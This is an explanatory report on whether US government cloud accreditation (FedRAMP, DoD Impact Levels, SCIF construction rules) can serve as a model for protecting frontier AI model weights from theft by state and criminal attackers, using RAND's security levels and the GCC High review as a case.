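# Government cloud accreditation as a model for securing AI training clusters

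## Two scales of security: one for government data, one for model weights

In government cloud accreditation, United States officials approve a commercial cloud service to hold government data. They examine the service against a written standard, and a senior official then accepts the risk of using it. For sensitive data, cloud companies often build separate regions (groups of data centers that customers use as one location) and staff them with vetted people. For classified data, they also cut these regions off from the internet.

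Companies that train the most advanced AI models face a similar problem. Their most valuable asset, the model weights, often sits in data centers that belong to someone else, and foreign intelligence services have reason to want it. Accreditation is an obvious model to borrow, since Amazon already stores Secret government files under it. But the government and AI security researchers measure security on different scales, so any comparison has to start with that difference.

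### What a thief would take

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage.

The research organization RAND (2024) explains why a thief would want model weights by comparing costs. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting the data and research behind them. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights and computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is how the weights are arranged, and may be able to infer that from the weights. The owner's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the stolen copy, and the owner cannot get it back. By RAND's count, at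 least one leading model of its day, and perhaps a second, has already leaked permanently.

A state has further reasons to steal model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that works with AI labs and government specialists, predicts that the prime target will be a lab close to automating its own AI research. A rival state that took such a model could speed up its own progress. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) provides harder evidence of demand. It reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies drew billions of tokens out of American models, probably with their government's awareness, and so saved time and training costs. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which produces an imitation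 without any theft of weights. The advisory is therefore not evidence of break-ins, but it is evidence of a motive for them, since companies that go to that trouble for an imitation would presumably want the original model.

Labs could keep their weights on their own hardware if they owned enough of it. The main obstacles are money and electricity. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic leases SpaceX's Colossus data center for about $1.25 billion a month, through May 2029. One month's rent is roughly six times RAND's figure for the cost of training Gemini Ultra. Anthropic also uses Google's chips through a special company that buys them and leases them back, an arrangement that depends on the credit of the chipmaker Broadcom. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that contracted capacity may still lack permits and power, and that spreading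 its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others gives Anthropic some room for delays.

Each company that rents computing to an AI lab has its own guards, technicians, administrators and networks, which the lab does not control. Some are hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (here Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), which run cloud regions for government customers. Others are neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models.

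### RAND's scale: the attacker to stop

RAND's researchers based their scale on attackers' capabilities. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who helped them sort hacking operations into five classes by skill and resources. They then listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, including stealing passwords, bribing employees and seizing the building by military force, and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. A weight security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number.

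| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones who spray untargeted attacks at everyone |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
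| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups; the top nations can run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations on which such a state spends its best people and tools |

The same agency may be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but at SL5 it wants the target more. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attack as an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, in addition to access that their state has built up over decades. The assurance required is also weaker at SL5. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 will "likely" stop its attacker, while for SL5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim it will. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody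 could yet reach SL5, and the task force hopes to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029.

For each level, RAND lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum, but it says explicitly that these benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Saying that a cluster meets SL4 is therefore a prediction that a certain kind of attacker would fail. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels, where such predictions matter most. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels work better as goals for a lab than as a measure of the security it has achieved.

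### The government's scale: the data to protect

Federal agencies rate the possible harm from losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system's data, scoring each as low, moderate or high. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains that the system takes the highest of the three ratings. That rating corresponds to a baseline, a predefined set of security controls. Each control is a single requirement, such as logging what administrators do, and comes from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft SL5 Standard is an overlay, a set of changes and additions that adapts the catalogue to a special purpose.

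FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, applies this system to commercial clouds so that many agencies can rely on one assessment. Its three baselines were long called Low, Moderate and High. New rules rename them Class B, C and D and add a Class A for newcomers. FedScoop (2026) reports that these rules will be mandatory from January 1, 2027. RAND's benchmarks and Defense Department documents still use the older names, and most buyers will still see the term "FedRAMP High".

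The Defense Department has its own scale of four Impact Levels (IL), numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). IL6 is for data classified up to Secret. Classification has a separate legal basis, Executive Order 13526 (text from GovInfo), which lets officials mark information Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if the expected damage is "exceptionally grave".

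Approval at any of these levels ends in an authorization. *Cloud Security*, a guide from the General Services Administration (GSA), defines this as a senior official's decision to let a system operate, which "explicitly accepts security risks". The Defense Department splits this decision in two for clouds. DISA first grants a provisional authorization to a particular service, never to the whole company. Each customer's own official then relies on that document when deciding whether to accept the risk of a particular use. Reusing the authorization saves work, which is why Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertises it to military customers. FedRAMP also leaves the final decision to the customer. It certifies that a service has completed a standard assessment, but states that it does not grant authorization to operate or accept risk on any agency's behalf.

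The table below compares the levels. Most of the military examples come from DoD Cyber Exchange's *Cyber Exchange Current Cloud Service Providers 2025* (2025), and the IL2 example comes from Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*.

| Level | Data held | Who approves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low (Class B) | Unclassified; loss would do limited harm | The agency that uses the service, after FedRAMP certification | Any region certified at a higher class will usually do |
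| FedRAMP Moderate (Class C) | Unclassified; loss would do serious harm | As above | Cloudflare for Government, from 2022 until it moved up to High |
| FedRAMP High (Class D) | Unclassified; loss could be catastrophic | As above | AWS GovCloud |
| IL2 | Public and other non-controlled unclassified data | No separate approval: FedRAMP Moderate or High suffices | Google Cloud with its Assured Workloads controls |
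| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which by law or policy needs safeguarding | DISA | AWS GovCloud |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information; unclassified national security systems | DISA | AWS GovCloud |
| IL6 (Secret) | Classified information up to Secret | DISA | AWS Secret Region |
| Top Secret | Information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage | Intelligence agencies, outside DISA's guide | AWS's Top Secret cloud |

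The name "FedRAMP High" is misleading because it covers only the top of the unclassified part of the scale, and everything Secret or above lies beyond it. DISA states that FedRAMP's baselines do not address classified information, and FedRAMP excludes systems that process it even from Class D. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes how assessors start with the FedRAMP High baseline and add the Defense Department's own controls before granting IL6. But the department's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025) warns that FedRAMP is not enough for the department.

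FedRAMP High does not even imply a separate region, so a lab would be wrong to take it to mean a sealed building. The internet company Cloudflare won the certification for a service that runs on the same machines as its commercial network, as Evans, Lianza and Schaeufele explain in *Serving the most critical missions*. Software keeps the government's traffic inside American data centers. Evans, Lianza and Schaeufele regard the shared network as a strength because agencies get new features as soon as everyone else does, and for the agencies' purposes it may well be one.

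Real separation begins with classified data at IL6, where the provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government work and customers reach it over the military's Secret network or other approved circuits. Such a region is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet or the provider's commercial network. For the most sensitive intelligence, the room or building must also be approved as a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), which requires meeting the construction and access rules of a directive called ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues base their own physical requirements on those rules.

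### Why equal ranks do not mean equal security

There is some basis for matching levels on the two scales, because valuable data attracts capable attackers and a baseline for protecting it should therefore contain stronger defenses. RAND also borrows from government standards. Its SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP High, and its SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. But RAND lists each of these requirements alongside dozens of other measures, and never treats accreditation as proof that a lab has reached the level.

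The larger difficulty is that the government's scale grades the harm that would follow a loss, while RAND's grades the attacker who tries to cause it. An ambulance dispatch system may rate High because people would die if it went down, even if no spy has any interest in its contents. RAND's levels concern theft alone. The Defense Department's levels fit somewhat better, since they set requirements for confidentiality and integrity and leave extra availability to the contract. But DISA describes the expected harm at IL4, IL5 and IL6 identically, as a "serious adverse effect". The step from IL5 to IL6 depends on the data's legal status. IL6 requires real isolation but includes no finding about which attackers that isolation would stop.

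By default, the government's scale does not cover weights that a private lab trains for itself. They are not classified unless an official classifies them. DISA's definition of controlled unclassified information excludes information that a private company holds in its own systems and did not get from the executive branch. FedRAMP (2026) limits "federal customer data" to data that federal agencies own, and defines an incident as reportable when it affects or is likely to affect such data. If thieves copied a lab's weights from a certified cloud without touching any agency's files, the theft would not be a reportable incident under that definition.

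FedRAMP now tells agencies that a class reflects how much evidence a provider has promised to share, "not the level of security or protection provided." It notes that some companies with world-class security programs choose Class A or B to keep prices down. A low class is therefore poor evidence of weak security, and a high class mostly shows that the provider has promised to share a lot of evidence. RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, so handling the country's most sensitive data does not by itself put an organization at SL5, the top of RAND's scale.

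The SL5 Task Force has not worked out the conversion either. Thiergart and colleagues leave a detailed mapping from IL6 and FedRAMP High to SL5 for future revisions of their draft. Meanwhile, a provider renting a cluster to a lab will most likely offer FedRAMP High or IL5 accreditation. The lab then has to determine whether that accreditation shows that the cluster meets the weight security level it needs against the attacker it has in mind, perhaps a foreign intelligence service running a routine operation.

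## Earning and keeping a FedRAMP High authorization

A cloud provider that advertises FedRAMP High normally has two approvals. A federal agency has authorized the service for its own use, and FedRAMP has reviewed that agency's file and certified the service. Both approvals depend on evidence from the provider and from an assessor the provider pays, so a lab has to know how the two produce that evidence before deciding what the accreditation is worth.

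### The steps in order

The provider starts by categorizing the data it wants to hold. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, notes in *Federal Authorization Program Usage Increasing* (2024) that High is typical of systems for law enforcement, emergency services, finance and health. A cluster that only trains a private lab's models holds no federal data to categorize. Its owner could still seek High authorization, but would need an agency willing to use and sponsor the service.

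Next the provider draws the authorization boundary, the line around the hardware, software and staff that the approval will cover. The assessor tests what is inside it. A company can hold FedRAMP High for one set of services while a GPU cluster in the next building is outside the boundary, and a lab renting that cluster could not rely on the certification. As Cloudflare's case showed, the boundary does not have to enclose a separate region. White House policy, which FedRAMP quoted in a 2025 draft on system changes, is that the program should not push commercial clouds into building separate products for the government.

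The provider implements the High baseline inside the boundary. FedRAMP's current list for Class D has more than 400 controls, counting enhancements, in 18 families. Some are directly relevant to the theft of model weights, such as those requiring the provider to prevent exfiltration, analyze traffic for covert exfiltration, hold red-team exercises and prepare for insider threats. Others have little to do with theft, such as the 35 controls on contingency planning, which include an alternate processing site and backups at a second location. These are essential for an ambulance dispatch system, but each backup of a model's weights creates another copy that could be stolen.

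The provider then writes a system security plan explaining how it meets each control. Many controls contain blanks, called parameters, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account, which the provider fills in according to FedRAMP's guidance. Under the 2026 rules, the provider documents its controls in a Security Decision Record.

The provider hires a third-party assessment organization, a private firm approved by FedRAMP, to test the service. According to GAO, the assessor then writes a test plan with the agency's input, carries out the tests and reports the results. The provider responds with a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the flaws and tracks their repair. The agency reviews the whole package, asks for corrections and weighs the remaining risk. If its official accepts that risk, the agency signs an authorization to operate, so a service can be approved with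 known flaws.

FedRAMP reviews the package last, and the evidence must be recent. The provider must have checked the package within the previous seven days, and the assessor must have finished within the previous three months. An assessor can refresh a report up to nine months old by reviewing only what has changed. Evans and colleagues report that Cloudflare's sponsoring agency was NIST itself.

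Good figures on cost are scarce. GAO sent questionnaires to 13 providers, and the eight that could report costs estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million. These estimates are hard to compare because providers counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor's bill, while a small business's $3 million also included labor, contractors and infrastructure upgrades. Agencies estimated their own costs at $12,000 to $706,000 for each service they sponsored. GAO did not separate High from the lower levels, so the upper estimates are probably the better guide to High. An older FedScoop article, *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized*, gives a median of $2.25 million for four providers that owned their infrastructure. Three of them sold raw computing infrastructure, so they are the closest match to a GPU cloud.

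Federal News Network's *New report tries to bust FedRAMP myths about cost, usage* gives an average authorization time of about six months. That figure is old and comes from Coalfire, a firm that sells assessments. A cost of a few million dollars is small compared with the rent on a frontier cluster, so a GPU cloud would probably worry more about the delay than the fee.

### What the 2026 rules change

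The process above is known as Rev5, after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue. FedRAMP is replacing it with a process called 20x, which lets providers apply to FedRAMP directly, without an agency's authorization. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Time for a Change*, says the 2026 rules largely expect providers to define and justify their own security methods instead of following precise prescriptions. In return, FedRAMP wants fresher evidence, much of it in a form that software can read. A 20x provider at Class C must verify its machines at least every three days, while a Rev5 provider at the higher Class D must do so only monthly.

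According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), 20x opened for Classes B and C on August 31, 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full process at Class C, by early November. FedScoop reports that FedRAMP plans only a pilot for Class D, to start by the end of March 2027, and the program will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. For now, a provider that wants FedRAMP High has to use Rev5 and apply before that date. If the pilot overruns, there may be a period when nobody can apply for High.

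The word "certified" is also new. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP stopped calling its own approval "authorization" because people confused it with an agency's authorization to operate. A lab can check a provider's claim in the public Marketplace, where FedRAMP lists each service's type (Rev5 or 20x), path, class and number of agency authorizations. The lab should expect to check again, because the new rules are expected to last through December 31, 2028, according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), and Anthropic's lease on Colossus runs past that date.

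### What the Defense Department adds

For IL4 and IL5, the Defense Department reuses the FedRAMP assessment and adds its own requirements, an approach it calls FedRAMP+. These include more controls and different values for some parameters. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements?*, which follows an older edition of the department's guide, says that some requirements come from outside the NIST catalogue. The provider documents the additional controls in an addendum to its security plan.

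An IL4 authorization is not necessarily stricter than FedRAMP High. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) bases IL4 on moderate confidentiality and integrity, and IL5 on high. National security systems also need a baseline of at least FedRAMP High. A lab comparing two providers should therefore ask which FedRAMP baseline each provider's IL4 authorization is built on.

If one company's software runs on a second company's servers in a third company's data center, DISA's guide applies to all three, and the company with the contract is responsible for the other two. DISA does not authorize buildings by themselves. For unclassified work, the assessor checks a building's physical controls as part of the service that runs there, so a GPU company that leases data center space would have to include its landlord in the assessment. The company could lose its provisional authorization if it lost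 its FedRAMP approval or if a cloud service it relies on lost authorization, but DISA calls revocation "an extreme measure" and says it will work with the provider first.

### Keeping the authorization

An authorization describes a system as it was when tested, but cloud systems change constantly. Continuous monitoring is supposed to keep that description accurate. Under the older rules, which FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Scanning* keeps for reference, providers scanned their operating systems, web applications and databases at least once a month. According to FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Overview*, they also uploaded an updated inventory and a list of open flaws each month for agencies to review. An independent assessor tested the service again once a year.

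FedRAMP is phasing out monthly scanning. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered agencies to prioritize security fixes by risk, and FedRAMP (2026) responded that the monthly process was "insufficient". It brought its new rules forward by about six months, to December 7, 2026. Providers that are not ready may keep their certification under a corrective action plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification.

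FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets a new schedule under which a Class D provider should check samples of similar machines every day, anything likely to drift from its intended configuration every seven days, and the rest every month. The time allowed for a fix depends on how badly the flaw could hurt agencies, whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit it, and whether it is reachable from the internet. That time is counted from when the provider evaluates the flaw.

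| Potential impact on agencies | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (worst) | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| 4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| 3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| 2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

FedRAMP says providers "should" meet these deadlines, not that they "must". A provider can also meet a deadline without removing the flaw, by reducing the danger enough to lower the flaw's rating. Because the ratings measure harm to agencies, a flaw that exposed a lab's weights but no federal data could get a low rating, and the provider could leave it open for months without breaking any rule. A lab that wants the 12-hour deadline to apply to its weights will have to write that into its contract.

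A GPU cluster's thousands of nearly identical servers make this kind of monitoring easier. Under the older rules, a provider could treat 1,000 servers with the same system build as a single inventory item and scan a random sample, if it showed that the machines were identical and both the assessor and the agency agreed. The new rules also permit sampling. Sampling works well for finding flaws that every machine shares, but the daily sample will probably miss a single server that a spy has tampered with.

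### Adding GPUs or a data hall

AI clusters change faster than most government systems, so the rules on changes matter more to them. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* sets out the older process, under which any change beyond routine upkeep needed an agency's approval. The provider met the agency's official, wrote a change request and hired an assessor, who prepared a test plan. The provider could make the change only after the official approved both the request and the plan. The assessor then tested the result, and the official could accept it or tell the provider to fix or undo it. A provider with new GPUs would have had to wait for approval of its request and test plan before adding them to the certified service.

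FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) replaces approval with notice. Existing Rev5 providers must adopt it from January 1, 2027, with a grace period to June 1. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) gives the reasons as lightening the burden on agencies and getting them new capabilities "without undue delay". None of the published examples mentions GPUs, but the tests for each category would probably sort a growing cluster like this:

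| Change to a certified cluster | Likely category | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| More servers of a type already in use, in an existing hall | Routine | None |
| A new GPU generation that needs some adjustment to security procedures | Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| A new GPU generation that comes with a new management system | Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 after finishing and 5 after testing |
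| A new data hall, with large amounts of federal data moving in | Transformative | As above |

Suppose the new GPUs arrive with new firmware and drivers, but the provider keeps its management software and most of its procedures. It would check its security plan, scan a sample of the new machines, put them into service, confirm that they are configured securely, and tell its agencies within two weeks afterward. If it also replaced the software that assigns jobs to machines, it would have to announce its plans to the agencies six weeks ahead and should consider bringing in an assessor before it starts. Even then, the agencies would have no formal right to veto the change, though FedRAMP can still require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance.

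The provider decides which category applies. It must record its reasoning and show it to FedRAMP on request, but it has an interest in choosing the lighter category. It can more easily choose lighter treatment for a hall built only to train a private lab's models, because no federal data moves into it. The provider might classify the hall as an adaptive change, or leave it outside the boundary, where FedRAMP's rules do not apply. A tenant that depends on the accreditation needs a contract that names the halls and hardware inside the boundary and requires advance notice of changes.

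### How GCC High got through

ProPublica showed in March 2026 how the process can fail even when the reviewers do their jobs. Its reporters reconstructed FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and Teams, for sensitive government work. They used internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

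The Justice Department authorized Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and began using it. The authorization package reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted. Microsoft said that drawing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers offered to start with just the email service. After some months, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that did not show where along the route data is encrypted and decrypted. Two assessors that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and then Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the full picture either, according to a former reviewer.

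By October 2023 FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft to start over. Microsoft protested, and the Justice Department, which by then depended on the product, sided with the company. In 2024 a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a new team, which got through only two of the many services. The team found fundamental problems with scanning and with fixing flaws on time, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

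FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. Its reviewers had written that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". The authorization came with conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. Agencies had been free to adopt the product during the nearly five-year review, and their use of it had become the main argument for approval.

Microsoft says that it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, fixed problems where possible, has met the conditions, and never received the 2024 findings. John Bergin, its liaison with FedRAMP, said the lack of any standard for the diagrams was to blame and compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise". His complaint has some merit, but members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. Bergin himself called the 2024 findings "pretty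 damning" when a reporter read them to him. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

GSA, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer written questions about GCC High. It said that the program now has stronger oversight, and that having providers pay their assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it privately what they would not put in writing about a client, which suggests that it knew the arrangement discouraged candor. GSA also said that FedRAMP does not judge whether a service is secure enough, and only makes sure that agencies have the information to decide, but according to the reviewers, agencies did not have that information about GCC High.

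FedRAMP now has less capacity to push back. After cuts in 2025, it has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, yet it is approving services at a record pace. The most expensive authorization in GAO's survey cost its provider more than a third of FedRAMP's annual budget. Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the program has become little more than a rubber stamp. They may be too harsh on 20x, whose automated checks could catch a badly configured server faster than a small staff reading monthly reports. It is harder to see how those checks would have revealed that the GCC High file lacked an explanation of the system's design.

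Some of this story is specific to office software. People familiar with Microsoft's technology blamed decades-old code for the trouble with the diagrams. A GPU cluster offers fewer services and a newer company has less old code, so the cluster's diagrams should be easier to draw. But the reviewers' question applies directly to model weights, and a lab should be able to get a precise answer about where in the cluster the weights exist unencrypted and who can reach those machines. Accreditation doesn't guarantee that anyone else got such an answer. For example, the Justice Department learned from reporters, not from the security plan, that engineers in China were helping to maintain its Microsoft cloud.

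AI labs will also face pressure to approve a system they already use. A lab that starts a training run before it has seen the data flow diagrams will have the same reasons to overlook gaps that the Justice Department had, since stopping would mean moving the weights and finding thousands of GPUs elsewhere. The lab has the most leverage before it signs the lease, when it can still require the diagrams and the assessor's full report.

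## Building an air-gapped region for Secret and Top Secret work

Unlike a FedRAMP High service, a cloud for classified data needs its own air-gapped region. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all have such regions. Most of the standards for these regions are public, but the files showing how well the companies met them are not.

### Who built the regions, and who paid

Amazon opened GovCloud, its region for unclassified government work, in 2011. Its classified business began with a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) contract called Commercial Cloud Services, or C2S, which the agency put out for bids in June 2012. According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the winner was to install a copy of its public cloud on government premises, with changes where necessary, and run it for the intelligence agencies. The winner had 270 days to begin operating, and the agencies could order up to $600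 million of services over the first four years.

The CIA chose Amazon in February 2013, although Amazon's evaluated price was about $148 million and IBM's was $94 million. The agency was paying over 50% more for a cloud that would behave like the commercial one. One complaint about IBM was that its public cloud did not seem able to add computers automatically when a customer's own application needed more. IBM protested and GAO partly agreed, but that October the Court of Federal Claims let the award stand. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Wheeler (2013) described the CIA's request as one for a "custom clone" of a public cloud, under a contract that could last ten years.

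AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* dates the company's first Top Secret region to 2014, its first Secret region to 2017 and its second Top Secret region to 2021. Rama reported in *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* that the 2017 region came under the same CIA contract and that Amazon opened it to agencies outside the intelligence community. AWS announced the launch of the second Secret region at its 2025 conference.

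Microsoft began with two Secret regions, which it offered to selected customers before officials had accredited them (Microsoft, *Announcing Azure Government Secret private preview and expansion of DoD IL5*). It opened its Top Secret regions in August 2021, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft touts top secret cloud as 'generally available'* (2021). Oracle (2020) announced regions for both levels together, and Content Engine's *US DoD Accredits Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) for Top Secret Missions* (2022) reported that the Defense Department had accredited them. Google already had Top Secret accreditation when Palmer (2025), a vice president in its public sector business, announced that it had reached IL6.

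| Company | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | First region 2017, second 2025 | First region 2014, second 2021 |
| Microsoft | Available before August 2021; now three regions | August 2021 |
| Oracle | Announced September 2020 | Announced September 2020; Defense Department accreditation by February 2022 |
| Google | IL6 authorization May 2025 | Authorized before May 2025 |

The later regions are harder to tie to particular contracts. ExecutiveBiz's *Google Distributed Cloud Achieves DOD Impact Level 6 Authorization* mentions Google's work for the Navy under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Defense Department cloud contract. DISA allows only companies under contract to the Defense Department or another federal agency to provide IL6 services. A company can build a region before seeking accreditation, as Microsoft did, but it risks building one that no agency wants.

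C2S is also an imperfect precedent for a private AI cluster because Amazon built the cloud on premises that the government already controlled. A GPU company renting space in a commercial data center would have to establish that control itself.

### The building

For the most sensitive intelligence, the region has to sit inside a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Under *ICS 705-1*, a standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, planning starts when the government official who will later decide whether to accredit the facility agrees to sponsor it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sets out the detailed construction rules.

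Before the construction contract is awarded, a site security manager has to write a plan for protecting the building site, and the accrediting official has to approve it. Within the United States, American companies should do the work, preferably using American citizens as workers. The security manager inspects the site throughout construction and can have guards check identities and search vehicles.

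These rules favor new buildings. A company converting an existing GPU hall may renovate it and keep a brick or concrete wall that is as strong as the standard wall, but it cannot retroactively supervise the people who laid the original cables. The center also warns that manufacturers' claims about containers and modular structures "built to SCIF standards" may be inaccurate, so a prefabricated data hall sold with that claim may not meet the standards.

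A region that holds only Secret defense data does not need a SCIF, because DISA asks only for a facility approved to process classified information at that level or above. But Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503* describes the company's Secret facilities as meeting ICD 705, and Oracle (2024) makes the same claim for its regions. Using one type of building for both levels presumably saves a provider from designing two.

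The standard SCIF wall is three layers of drywall on ordinary studs, with insulation to muffle conversations. Some facilities also need steel mesh or plywood inside the wall. The center gives a design for a vault with eight inches of reinforced concrete, but most SCIFs are not vaults.

How strong the wall must be depends partly on how staff store information inside. *Secure Design* (2026), an architects' guide from emersion DESIGN, distinguishes closed storage, in which staff lock all protected material in government-approved safes when they are not using it, from open storage, in which they can leave it out. Staff cannot lock running servers in safes, so a data hall would most likely count as open storage.

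An open-storage SCIF needs the stronger wall, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. But if the site has what the center calls security in depth, the accrediting official can accept the drywall version and a response time of 15 minutes. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify as security in depth, and many large data center campuses already have one.

Someone could pull some drives out of a rack in fifteen minutes, so the enclosure's security depends on the fence, the alarms and the encryption on the drives. DISA requires clouds at every Impact Level to be able to encrypt the department's stored data, but that encryption doesn't cover the weights a training cluster holds in memory while it works on them.

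An unoccupied SCIF must have an intrusion detection system, with motion sensors inside and special switches on the doors. The system must be independent of the fire alarm and produce no more than one false alarm in 30 days for each section it covers, because guards who expect false alarms eventually respond more slowly. If the system fails, cleared staff must occupy the SCIF, or guards must watch its perimeter, until it works again.

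There can be only one main entrance. If a machine controls entry, it must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The chance that it admits the wrong person must be no higher than one in 10,000.

**Power and cooling.** The center seems to have written much of the specification with offices in mind. It devotes a chapter to stopping people outside from overhearing conversations, which isn't the main danger in a room full of loud server fans. The rules on openings are a much bigger problem for a data hall. Builders must keep holes in the perimeter to a minimum, and electrical supplies should enter at a single point. Any duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of letter paper, generally needs steel bars or a grille, plus a hatch so that inspectors can check them.

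A GPU hall needs many large openings for power and cooling, and its designers would have to reconcile them with these rules. The facility's records must also identify every external connection to the systems that control its cooling, lighting and power. A data center company that manages all its cooling from one central office would have to declare that connection and explain how it stops attackers from using the connection.

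Electronic equipment gives off faint radio and electrical signals, and an eavesdropper can sometimes recover data from them. TEMPEST is the government's name for this problem and for the measures against it. A government specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, reviews the building plans and recommends countermeasures, such as metal foil inside the walls and a nonconducting section in a metal pipe to keep it from carrying signals outside.

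The specialist calls for shielding only when signals would still be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the area around the equipment in which security staff could find and remove an eavesdropper. A hall in the middle of a large guarded campus may therefore need less shielding than the same hall on a city street. The lists of technical threats that the specialist consults are classified. A lab told only that a building meets ICD 705 does not know whether the walls contain any shielding.

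**Cabling.** As far as possible, communication cables enter the SCIF through one opening, where inspectors can see them. Staff must account for the use of every cable from the point of entry. They remove unused wires or bind and ground them, and disconnect and cap unused optical fibers. A cable that carries unencrypted compartmented intelligence between SCIFs must run through a protected distribution system, a physically secured conduit built to a separate national standard.

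That last rule would affect the layout of a training cluster. If one cluster filled two separately accredited halls, its operator would have to encrypt the traffic between them or secure the whole route. Putting both halls inside one perimeter would avoid the need for either, but would require a larger SCIF.

### The network

AWS and Oracle call a cloud region "air-gapped" when it is cut off from public networks, even though authorized users can still reach it from other places. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, and on the same page offers customers dedicated high-bandwidth links into it. Oracle describes its air-gapped regions as "completely isolated from the internet", but according to its data sheet they do connect to classified government networks, and only to those.

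*Defending sovereign workloads* (Banasik and Byrd, 2024) describes Google's air-gapped product as a "disconnected private cloud environment". When any provider calls a cluster air-gapped or disconnected, a lab should ask for a list of every network the cluster connects to, including those for administration and building controls.

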